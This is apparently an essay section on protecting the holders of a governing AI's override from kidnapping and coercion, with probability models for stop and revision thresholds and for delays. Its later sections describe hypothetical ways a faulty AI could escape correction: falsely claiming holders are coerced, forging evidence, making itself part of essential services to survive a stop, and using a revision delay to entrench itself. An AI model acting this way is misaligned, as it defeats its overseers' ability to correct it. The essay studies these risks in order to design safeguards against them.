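One way to build a vault is to sign the permitted transfers in advance and then destroy the key that signed them. Nobody can then authorise any other transfer, even under torture. This is close to James Sargent's time lock. It also has the weakness that Joseph Heywood discovered at Northfield, because an attacker may not believe that the key is gone. *Bitcoin Covenants* (2020) compares this method with two that need no deleted key, one of which also lets an owner prove that the restriction is real. When the paper appeared, both required Bitcoin's users to agree to change its rules first.

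The clearest evidence that delays help comes from exchanges. In two of the attacks that Ordekian and colleagues studied, the victims gave in and started a transfer, but the exchange's 24-hour delay let them report it and stop the payment. They could therefore comply while the attackers were present, without having to use a secret signal or convince anyone that they couldn't pay.

These are only two cases, and both depended on the victims being free within a day. A 24-hour delay would have outlasted the attack near Le Mans, where the men left after 40 minutes, though they might have stayed longer if they had known about it. It wouldn't have outlasted the kidnapping Roberts mentions, in which a couple was held for three days over about $300,000 in bitcoin. As with the time lock, a determined attacker who knew about the delay would plan to hold the victims longer.

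The authorities can sometimes recover a ransom after it is paid. On April 17, 2026, kidnappers in Malaysia seized a South Korean man, held him for four days and released him after his family paid 3 million USDT, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. According to CertiK, the authorities then froze and recovered 2.46 million of it, or 82%. The hostage was already safe, so the kidnappers could no longer punish him for the recovery.

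That was possible because the company behind USDT can freeze it. A British victim whom CertiK calls Sillytuna lost about $24 million in a different cryptocurrency. The attackers allegedly converted much of it into Monero, which hides who pays whom.

### When the victim cannot pay enough

Vaults and split keys protect the money first. The attackers may still be in the house when they learn that they can't have it.

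A decoy wallet holds a modest but believable sum that the victim can surrender at once, in the hope that the attacker will leave without finding the real savings. It resembles the two-password scheme, except that the attacker gets real money. The *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* recommends decoy wallets. Ordekian and colleagues go further and suggest software that could produce a false proof that a wallet is empty. If such software became common, however, attackers would also stop believing people whose wallets really were empty.

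A decoy wallet works only if the attacker doesn't know roughly how much the victim owns. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a French tax official stole and sold records listing wealthy owners' addresses and holdings. A gang with those records would know that a small wallet wasn't the victim's whole fortune.

The worst reported case of this kind is the killing of Roman and Anna Novak in the United Arab Emirates in October 2025. According to the *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report*, the kidnappers lured them to a business meeting, tortured them for access to a supposed $500 million, and killed them when their wallets held less than expected. Being unable to pay did not protect them, though the report doesn't attribute the shortfall to a split key, a delay or a decoy. The couple may simply have had less money than the kidnappers believed.

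Paying doesn't guarantee safety either. In late 2025, two attackers in Vienna tortured Danylo Kuzmin, the 21-year-old son of a Ukrainian politician, until he revealed the passwords to two wallets. They took about $200,000 and then killed him. One of them was an acquaintance he could have identified. This fits the warning by Iqbal and colleagues that even a calculating kidnapper may kill a witness.

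In January 2025, a partial ransom payment helped save a hostage. Kidnappers in France seized David Balland, a co-founder of the wallet company Ledger, and his partner, and demanded €10 million. They cut off one of his fingers and sent a video of his hand to his business associates. Roberts reports that investigators paid one bitcoin to buy time. Police rescued Balland after two days, and found his partner when they stopped the car where other gang members were holding her.

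The attackers hurt Balland to put pressure on the people who could pay. Splitting control of an override could lead to similar violence, since an attacker who holds one signer has a reason to hurt that person where the others can see it. Negotiators can't gain time by handing over part of a revision order, as they might with part of a ransom, but they might offer a small, reversible order instead, if the override allowed one.

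### Seven named people and a metal key

Cryptocurrency owners usually try to stay anonymous, but the people who help to control the internet's root signing key identify themselves publicly. The domain name system translates names such as those of websites into numerical addresses, and since 2010 a digital signature at its top level has let computers check that the answers are genuine. The non-profit ICANN keeps copies of the key in tamper-resistant devices at two guarded sites, in Virginia and California.

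Under the arrangement ICANN set up in 2010, each site has seven volunteers called crypto officers, and at least three must take part to use the key there. Another seven hold shares of a second key, which unlocks encrypted backups of the first, and recovering a backup takes five of them. ICANN publishes the volunteers' names. It holds the signing ceremonies about four times a year, follows a public script, and streams them online.

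An attacker thus knows whom to kidnap, but capturing three crypto officers would not be enough. Each officer carries only a metal key to a safe-deposit box inside the site. The smart cards that activate the signing device stay in those boxes, and ICANN's staff control access to the room and the safes. These volunteers can't sign anything at home, even under threat. They would have to go to the site and do something unscheduled in front of staff who know the script.

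Having two sites also makes it hard to block use of the key. An attacker would have to stop five of the seven officers at one site to prevent a ceremony there, and another five at the other site, which has its own seven, making ten in all. Signing still takes only three officers at either site. ICANN can keep the number that low because the guards, the staff and the public script provide much of the protection.

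Delays cause little trouble because each ceremony normally produces signatures for months ahead. In February 2020 a safe in California would not open, and ICANN postponed the ceremony for a few days while a locksmith drilled into it. That April, because the pandemic prevented travel, several officers sent their metal keys to ICANN's staff and watched the ceremony by video. The staff produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, to delay the next ceremony. This kept the system running, but the officers had given their keys to the organisation they were supposed to check independently.

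No kidnapping of one of these volunteers is publicly known. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a stolen root key would be most useful to someone who could also tamper with internet traffic, and network operators would replace the key once they learned of the theft. The ceremonies show that an organisation can publish its key holders' names and still make each of them nearly useless to a kidnapper, but nobody has tested this against an attacker who could gain control of a country.

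## 2023 to 2026: applying the defences to an AI override

Nobody yet holds an override in the full sense. The nearest equivalent is the power to stop or change the leading AI systems, and the companies that build them hold most of it.

### Who can stop or change today's systems

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, splits control between its founders and a trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the lawyers who drafted the trust, explains that a group of experts in AI and ethics would gain the power over time to elect most of the company's directors. The founders' part appeared in Anthropic's filing to go public. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a single share, held through a company the seven co-founders own, with 50.1% of the vote on almost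 everything else shareholders decide.

None of this gives anyone direct control over the AI. Trustees elect directors, directors oversee managers, and managers instruct engineers, so an order that began with a coerced vote would have to pass through many people who could question it. This chain protects well against a forced change, but it would be far too slow for an emergency stop.

If most of the founders can't agree how to vote their share, it follows the split among public shareholders. An override could borrow this rule by handing a deadlocked decision to a larger group, so that an attacker who silenced some of the holders would not automatically get his way. The trust is harder to learn from because, as *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes, its governing agreement is not public, so outsiders can't check how anyone could change or dissolve it. By Schelling's reasoning,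 a safeguard has to be visible to deter attackers.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models requires them to accept shutdown (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). In October 2026 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for an "emergency brake" on the advanced models that companies use, so that an authorised person could "pause or shut down a model mid-task" at any time (Constantin, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, 2026).

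Nadella was worried about a compromised model, but a person who can stop the model could also be compromised. In most companies that would do little harm, since a forced stop might spoil a day's work, so it makes sense to let one person stop the system. If the system ran a country's hospitals, the same rule would let a single kidnapping disrupt them all.

Governments can stop AI systems too. The Stack's *Microsoft CEO warns over concentrated AI model dependency, “hollowed out” firms* mentions that the United States forced Anthropic to cut off worldwide access to two flagship models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Any count of override holders would have to include officials with such power, even if the design doesn't name them.

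One suggestion for spreading the power to stop AI much more widely is to give remote off switches to developers, company directors and several political leaders, any of whom could act alone, and perhaps to let the United States and China hold switches for each other's laboratories. Any holder with a serious safety concern could then force a company to deal with it. But a kidnapper who captured any one of them would gain the same leverage. If the switch belonged to a rival country, the country whose laboratory was shut down might mistake a coerced shutdown for a hostile act.

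Forethought wants several independent groups to share access to advanced AI, and wants information security that holds even against a company's own executives. These measures also help against kidnappers, because a coerced executive can give an attacker only powers the executive has. If a chief executive can't secretly change a model, kidnappers have much less reason to seize the chief executive's children.

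RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) covers a related problem, the theft of a model's weights. These are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who has them can run the model without its owner's safeguards. The report lists 38 ways to steal them, including extorting staff. It advises companies to keep the weights on few machines, give few people access to them, and run a programme against insider threats. Limiting access leaves an attacker fewer employees to coerce but makes each of them a more valuable target, as with the coded locks on nuclear weapons.

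### Threats against AI staff

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. Federal prosecutors accuse a 20-year-old of travelling from Texas to kill the head of an AI company (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). Local News Matters (2026) reports that officers also found a document, allegedly his, with the names and supposed addresses of several AI chief executives and investors. He has pleaded not guilty to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson.

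Five days after the attack, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of the company's top executives was going to be killed and that he needed to warn someone. Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026), in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, found records of the visit, which ended without violence or an arrest. The same month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened extreme violence against employees' children.

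In none of these accounts does anyone demand control of a model. Where a motive was reported, it was hatred of AI or a grievance against a company, and people with such motives would be more likely to want an AI stopped than revised. But the threats have already reached homes and children, even though AI staff have far less power than an override holder would. A holder's family would need protection from the day the holder was appointed, and perhaps from the day the holder was first considered.

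An attacker may not need a hostage. In December 2024 the FBI warned that criminals were using AI to imitate the voice of a relative in trouble, sometimes to demand a ransom. A year later it warned that criminals were altering pictures from social media to make false proof that they were holding someone. They sometimes send the pictures in messages that soon disappear, so that the family has little time to examine them. The FBI told people to look for missing scars or tattoos and odd proportions in the photographs, to agree on a family code word, and to try to reach the relative before paying.

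Looking for missing tattoos will help less as image generators improve. The other two pieces of advice should last longer, because they don't depend on the quality of the fake. Even a short delay helps against a fake kidnapping, since the holder will know the threat is false as soon as he speaks to his daughter. An attacker who knew this would make the threat while she was on a plane, or would keep the holder from calling anyone.

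Faked kidnappings make it easy to threaten many override holders at once, from another country, without guards or a hiding place. They also make real kidnappings more dangerous. If people have learned to doubt photographs, a kidnapper who does have a hostage may hurt her to prove it. Colleagues who have dealt with several false alarms may dismiss a real threat.

### A design with nine holders

Suppose a governing AI has nine override holders. Any two can stop it, and any five can revise it. An attacker targets all nine and has an independent 10% chance of coercing each one. All of these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often such attacks would succeed, so the results are useful for comparing rules but not as forecasts.

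The chance of coercing exactly *j* of the nine holders is

C(9, *j*) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9⁹⁻ʲ,

where C(9, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* people out of nine. There are 126 ways to pick five, so the chance of exactly five is 126 × 0.00001 × 0.6561, or about 0.0008. Adding the chances of six, seven, eight and nine brings it to 0.0009. To block an order, the attacker must leave too few free holders to reach the threshold.

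| Order | Holders needed to force it | Chance | Holders needed to block it | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision (any five) | 5 | 0.0009 | 5 | 0.0009 |
| Stop (any two) | 2 | 0.23 | 8 | 0.00000008 |

The attacker forces a revision in about one campaign in 1,100 and a stop in more than one in five, but blocks a stop in only one in 12 million. The two-holder rule therefore suits a society that fears a runaway AI much more than an interruption of its services.

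If any one of the nine could stop the system alone, as with the widely shared off switches, the chance of a forced stop would rise to 0.61. If a stop required three people, that chance would fall to 0.05. An attacker would still have to silence seven people to block a stop, and the chance of that is about three in a million. On these figures, requiring three people looks clearly better than requiring two, but the figures leave out that holders sleep, travel and fall ill, and that some may honestly doubt there is an emergency. With a system as persuasive as a superintelligence, it might be hard to find even two who agreed.

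The results depend heavily on the 10% chance of coercing each holder. If cheap fakes or a better-funded gang raised that chance to 30%, the chance of a forced revision would rise from 0.0009 to 0.10. At 50% it would be 0.50, and splitting control among nine people would protect against a forced revision no better than trusting one.

### One operation against everyone

The calculation also assumes that the nine attacks are unconnected, which is its least realistic assumption. The holders might all attend the same meeting, rely on the same bodyguards or live under a government that can arrest them in one night. At Foros, one operation cut Gorbachev off from everybody.

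Suppose there is a 2% chance that a single operation takes all nine, and that otherwise the attacks are independent as before. The chance of a forced revision becomes

0.02 + (0.98 × 0.0009) ≈ 0.021.

This is 23 times the earlier figure, and the single operation accounts for about 96% of it. Raising the threshold would hardly help, because the chance of a forced revision would still be 0.02 even if all nine had to agree. The operation barely changes the chance of a forced stop, from 0.23 to 0.24, but it raises the chance of a blocked stop from one in 12 million to one in 50.

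Under the earlier attack condition, an attack for a prize worth 10,000 is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 1%. A 0.09% chance would therefore deter a calculating attacker, but a 2.1% chance would not.

The risks can be linked even if nobody seizes all the holders at once. Suppose that half of all attackers are incompetent and never coerce anyone, while the other half have a 20% chance with each holder. The average chance per holder is still 10%, but the chance of a forced revision is now about 1%, eleven times what it would be with nine independent 10% chances, because an attacker who succeeds with one holder is more likely to succeed with the next.

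Reducing that 2% would be more useful than adding a tenth or eleventh holder. Holders could live in different countries, under different police forces, with guards who report to different people. They could avoid gathering in one place, or at least have some members always stay away. However, colleagues who rarely meet are worse at noticing when something is wrong with one of them. Small meetings with changing members would preserve some of the holders' familiarity with one another without putting everyone in the same room.

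Spreading holders across countries also increases the number of governments that might threaten them. A government that can arrest two holders within its borders can't force a revision alone, but it can force a stop under the two-holder rule. A limit of one holder per country would remove that danger, but not the danger of allied governments acting together.

### How long an attacker can stay hidden

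If somebody has the same chance of discovering the coercion on every day of a delay, and a day without discovery tells the attacker nothing about the next, the chance of staying hidden for *t* days is

(1 − *h*)ᵗ,

where *h* is the daily chance of discovery.

| Daily chance of discovery | Still hidden after 7 days | Still hidden after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, perhaps for a kidnapped holder | 0.48 | 0.04 |
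| 1%, perhaps for a quiet threat to relatives | 0.93 | 0.74 |

A week's delay would thus catch about half of the kidnappings and hardly any of the quiet threats. A month's delay would catch nearly all the kidnappings but miss three quarters of the threats. The delay would have to last 315 days to catch quiet threats as reliably as a month's delay catches kidnappings.

Making discovery more likely is better than lengthening the delay. Raising the daily chance of discovery from 1% to 5% would cut the attacker's chance of staying hidden for a 30-day delay from 0.74 to 0.21. Doubling the delay to 60 days, with the daily chance still at 1%, would only cut it to 0.55. Every holder could talk privately, at short and irregular intervals, with someone who knows them well and also speaks to their family. These conversations would have to be routine, because meeting only when colleagues were suspicious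 would warn the attacker.

Assuming a constant daily chance of discovery is a simplification. If a kidnapped holder misses a meeting, someone will probably notice in the first two days or not until much later. At Northern Bank, nobody noticed during a whole working shift that two employees' families were being held hostage. With a standing threat, discovery may depend mostly on whether the holder tells someone, and people who have kept quiet for a month may find it harder to speak with each further week.

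Delay and split control strengthen each other if discovering one victim is enough to cancel the order, because coercion of several holders is harder to hide during the delay than coercion of one. If the attacker has to control five holders, and each case has an independent 10% daily chance of discovery, the chance that all five stay hidden for a week is 0.9³⁵, or about 0.025, compared with 0.48 for one. Even if the attacker quietly threatens the holders' families instead, and each threat has only a 1% daily chance of discovery, the chance that all five stay hidden is 0.70 for a week and 0.22 for a month.

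The delay also helps against a single operation targeting all nine, which accounted for most of the risk. If such an operation had only the same 10% daily chance of discovery as a single kidnapping, a 30-day delay would cut the chance of a forced revision from 0.021 to about 0.0009, its level before the 2% for such an operation was included. At a 1% daily chance of discovery, it would fall only to 0.015, and the attack would still be worthwhile for the attackers.

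These figures assume that colleagues who discover coercion always cancel the order, but in London in 1942 and Moscow in 1991 the warnings arrived promptly and people explained them away. If colleagues cancelled only 80% of the coerced orders they discovered, the attacker's chance of getting through a 30-day delay would be 0.23 instead of 0.04. A fixed rule would be safer than relying on their judgement. It could suspend the revision after any credible report of coercion until an independent panel had met each holder in person, so nobody would have to decide whether the report was true.

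That rule creates another weakness, because anyone who can suspend a revision can also block it. If any one of the nine holders could suspend a revision, an attacker who wanted to protect a faulty AI would have a 0.61 chance of finding someone to coerce. Each suspension should therefore have a short time limit and a way to clear it. The people who clear it should come from outside the nine, because in the worst case all nine are captives.

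### Fast stops and slow revisions

The numbers are a reason to treat the two kinds of order differently. A stop should be quick, need few people and expire soon, because a governing AI that is causing a disaster has to stop within minutes, and a stop that attackers obtain lasts only until it expires. A revision should be slow and need many people, because one that attackers obtain can be permanent, and deciding what the AI should do instead takes longer anyway.

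The stop rule could require more holders for longer stops. Any two holders could stop the system for a day, three could extend the stop to a week, and five could extend it further. If an attacker had an independent 10% chance of coercing each holder, the chances of coercing enough holders for each step would be 0.23, 0.05 and 0.0009. Adding a 2% chance of one operation that coerces every holder would raise them to 0.24, 0.07 and 0.02. The attacker would also have to keep control of the holders while colleagues investigated a stop that everyone could see.

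The ladder would need a rule against starting again at the bottom. Otherwise two coerced holders could stop the system for a day, wait for it to restart, and stop it again. After one short stop expired, a second within the same month could require three or more holders who had not taken part in the first. But if the first stop had been genuine and the holders had run out of time, this rule would make a recurring fault harder to deal with.

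However, if essential services depended on the AI, even a one-day stop could kill people, and the order's expiry would not undo those deaths. Under the two-holder rule, an attacker has a better than one-in-five chance of causing such a stop.

How much damage a coerced stop does depends on how well people can manage without the system. Constantin reports Nadella's rule that no important outcome should depend on a single model alone. The Stack adds that Nadella regards being able to switch easily to another main model as a test of sovereignty. Both ideas are about companies, but they also apply to a governing AI. If hospitals and power stations could run for a week on simpler software and human staff, a forced stop would be an expensive nuisance. Keeping that ability would mean paying people to practise work that the AI normally does better, and governments might not keep paying for decades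 without an emergency.

A stop could also freeze new decisions and plans but keep the grid balanced and the ambulances moving under fixed instructions. Attackers would then gain much less by forcing a stop. But somebody has to decide in advance which services stay on, and a faulty AI could do harm through any of them. An AI trying to avoid correction would have a reason to make itself part of those services so that it kept running after a stop. People outside the system should therefore write the list of services and test it by stopping everything else.

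If a superintelligent AI has the wrong goals, a 30-day wait before revising them leaves them in place for 30 more days and warns the AI that people intend to change it. Unlike a time-delay safe, the AI could use the wait to persuade holders to change their minds, make itself harder to replace or discredit the people behind the order.

Stopping the system first and revising it afterwards would keep the faulty AI from acting during the month-long wait, but society would have to live without it for that month, and the ladder would have to allow a stop that long. On the figures above, a stop of more than a week needs the same five holders as the revision. If only two or three agree, the system will restart with its goals unchanged before anyone can correct it.

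An emergency track for urgent revisions would shorten the wait, but every determined attacker would use it. A narrower exception, which is easier to defend, would let holders quickly return the system to an earlier version that the public had already approved and lived with. An attacker could not use this to give the system goals of his own. He might still want an old version for a known flaw, so flawed versions would need to be removed regularly from the permitted list. Reverting also would not fix a fault present from the beginning.

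A slow revision process prolongs the harm a faulty AI is doing. If the AI is denying some group medical treatment, each week of delay added to protect against kidnappers is another week that group goes without treatment. A design that uses a 30-day delay because it sounds prudent may therefore be worse than one that uses 10 days and spends more on discovering coercion. With a 25% daily chance of discovery, an attacker would have about a 6% chance of staying hidden for 10 days, close to the 4% chance of staying hidden for 30 days with a 10% daily chance of discovery.

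### What a working AI could do about duress

All of these calculations leave out the governing AI, the most capable party involved. It might notice that a holder's voice had changed, that a child hadn't arrived at school or that a car had been parked outside a house for three nights. It could compare thousands of such signs continuously and learn what was normal for each holder, which SOE failed to do with its radio agents. This monitoring would raise the daily chance of discovery in the delay formula, perhaps to nearly 100%.

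A reputation for finding hostages quickly could also affect whether a parent raises a silent alarm. Bank employees stayed quiet largely because they didn't believe the police could find their families. If an override holder knew that the AI had found every hostage in the last ten years within an hour, raising the alarm might be the safest thing to do for the child. The same reputation might deter kidnappers from taking anyone, provided they were rational and the reputation was true.

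The AI could also avoid alarming the kidnapper by answering a coerced holder exactly as usual and letting a small test order go through while it traced the hostages. It might protect both the captives and everyone else more often than SOE's officers could, though some kidnappings have no good outcome.

The strongest argument for letting the AI refuse coerced orders is the case where an attacker captures all nine holders in a single operation. No colleague is then free to cancel an order, and the AI may be the only party left that can detect the attack and stop it. Human safeguards are weakest in this case, which also contributes most of the risk.

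### An AI that calls a correction coerced

A faulty AI could use the same power to escape correction. When the holders order a revision, it could announce that somebody is threatening them. It might believe this, because a system with a distorted view of its own conduct could see no other reason for sensible people to change it. A dishonest AI could forge the evidence. The technology used to frighten a father with a fake kidnapping can also convince his colleagues that he is acting under threat, and a superintelligence would presumably be much better at such fakes than the criminals the FBI described.

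Testing can't settle how often an AI would mistake a genuine revision for a coerced one. Suppose it does so 1% of the time when working properly and 60% of the time when faulty. If nine out of ten genuine revisions are made because the AI is faulty, it will wrongly reject about 54% of all genuine revisions, even though tests run while it was working properly would have shown an error rate of 1%.

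The value of a veto depends on how likely the AI is to need correcting. Suppose, as before, that attackers have a 0.021 chance of forcing a revision, and that the AI would catch 90% of forced revisions. The veto then has about a 0.019 chance of preventing one. Suppose also that a faulty AI would veto half of all genuine corrections. If a forced revision and a blocked correction are equally harmful, the veto does more good than harm only if the chance that the AI needs correcting is below about 4%. If a faulty AI would veto every correction, the limit falls to about 2%.

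People who are confident in the AI will therefore want it to have the veto, and others will not. But if the confident group is right that a serious fault is that unlikely, it is less clear why society should keep a revision order at all, since the order puts nine families in danger. People who think an override is necessary already accept that the AI might be wrong in ways they can't detect from inside the system, and its judgement about duress could be wrong in the same ways.

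Nadella's rules support the same conclusion. As Constantin reports them, no model should check its own work, and audits should not depend on the model under review. A governing AI would break both rules if it decided whether an order to revise it was valid. A second, independent AI could decide instead. But if the same company had built both AIs with similar methods, they might share the same fault. Forethought also warns that AI systems with hidden loyalties could pass them on to systems they help build.

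An AI secretly loyal to the attacker would also fail in the opposite way, by certifying that coerced holders were acting freely. If the human panel relied on that certification, it would be less likely to meet the holders in person, and the attacker would be better off than if the AI had no role.

A middle course is to let the AI warn people but not decide. It could report its suspicions to the panel that meets the holders, and a report could extend the wait before a revision once, by a fixed time such as a week. It would have no say over a stop. A faulty AI would probably trigger the extra week every time, so designers should count it as part of the normal delay. When the AI was sound, the panel would benefit from its observations. The panel would also have to stay out of the attacker's reach, which is easier if its members come from a large pool and learn only on the day that they are serving.

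This gives up some protection. In an operation against all nine holders, the AI could tell the panel, but if the panel was slow, frightened or captured as well, the AI would have to carry out the revision even if it correctly believed that kidnappers were behind it. Some people would find that intolerable in a system built to look after everyone's interests, but if the AI could refuse, nobody could correct it without its permission.

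Protecting the families raises a similar problem. To find a missing child quickly, the AI would need information on where the child normally is, who visits the house and what counts as an unusual day. The holders' relatives would live under constant surveillance, though some never agreed to the holder's job. More seriously, a faulty AI that guarded the holders' children could threaten them. Human guards who took no orders from the AI would protect the families less well, but they could ask it for help only after someone had gone missing, so it would have less information about the families in ordinary times.

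If the duress signal went only to the AI, a faulty system could ignore a real signal or invent one. American rules for nuclear materials already require a duress alarm to register in two separate stations. An override could similarly send one copy of the signal to the AI and another to people who don't depend on it. Each holder could also sign the signal with a private key, so that the AI would have to back any claim to have received one with a signature that only the holder's device should be able to produce. A superintelligence might steal the key, but it would find it harder to deceive a panel member who asked the holder, in private and in person, whether he had sent the signal.
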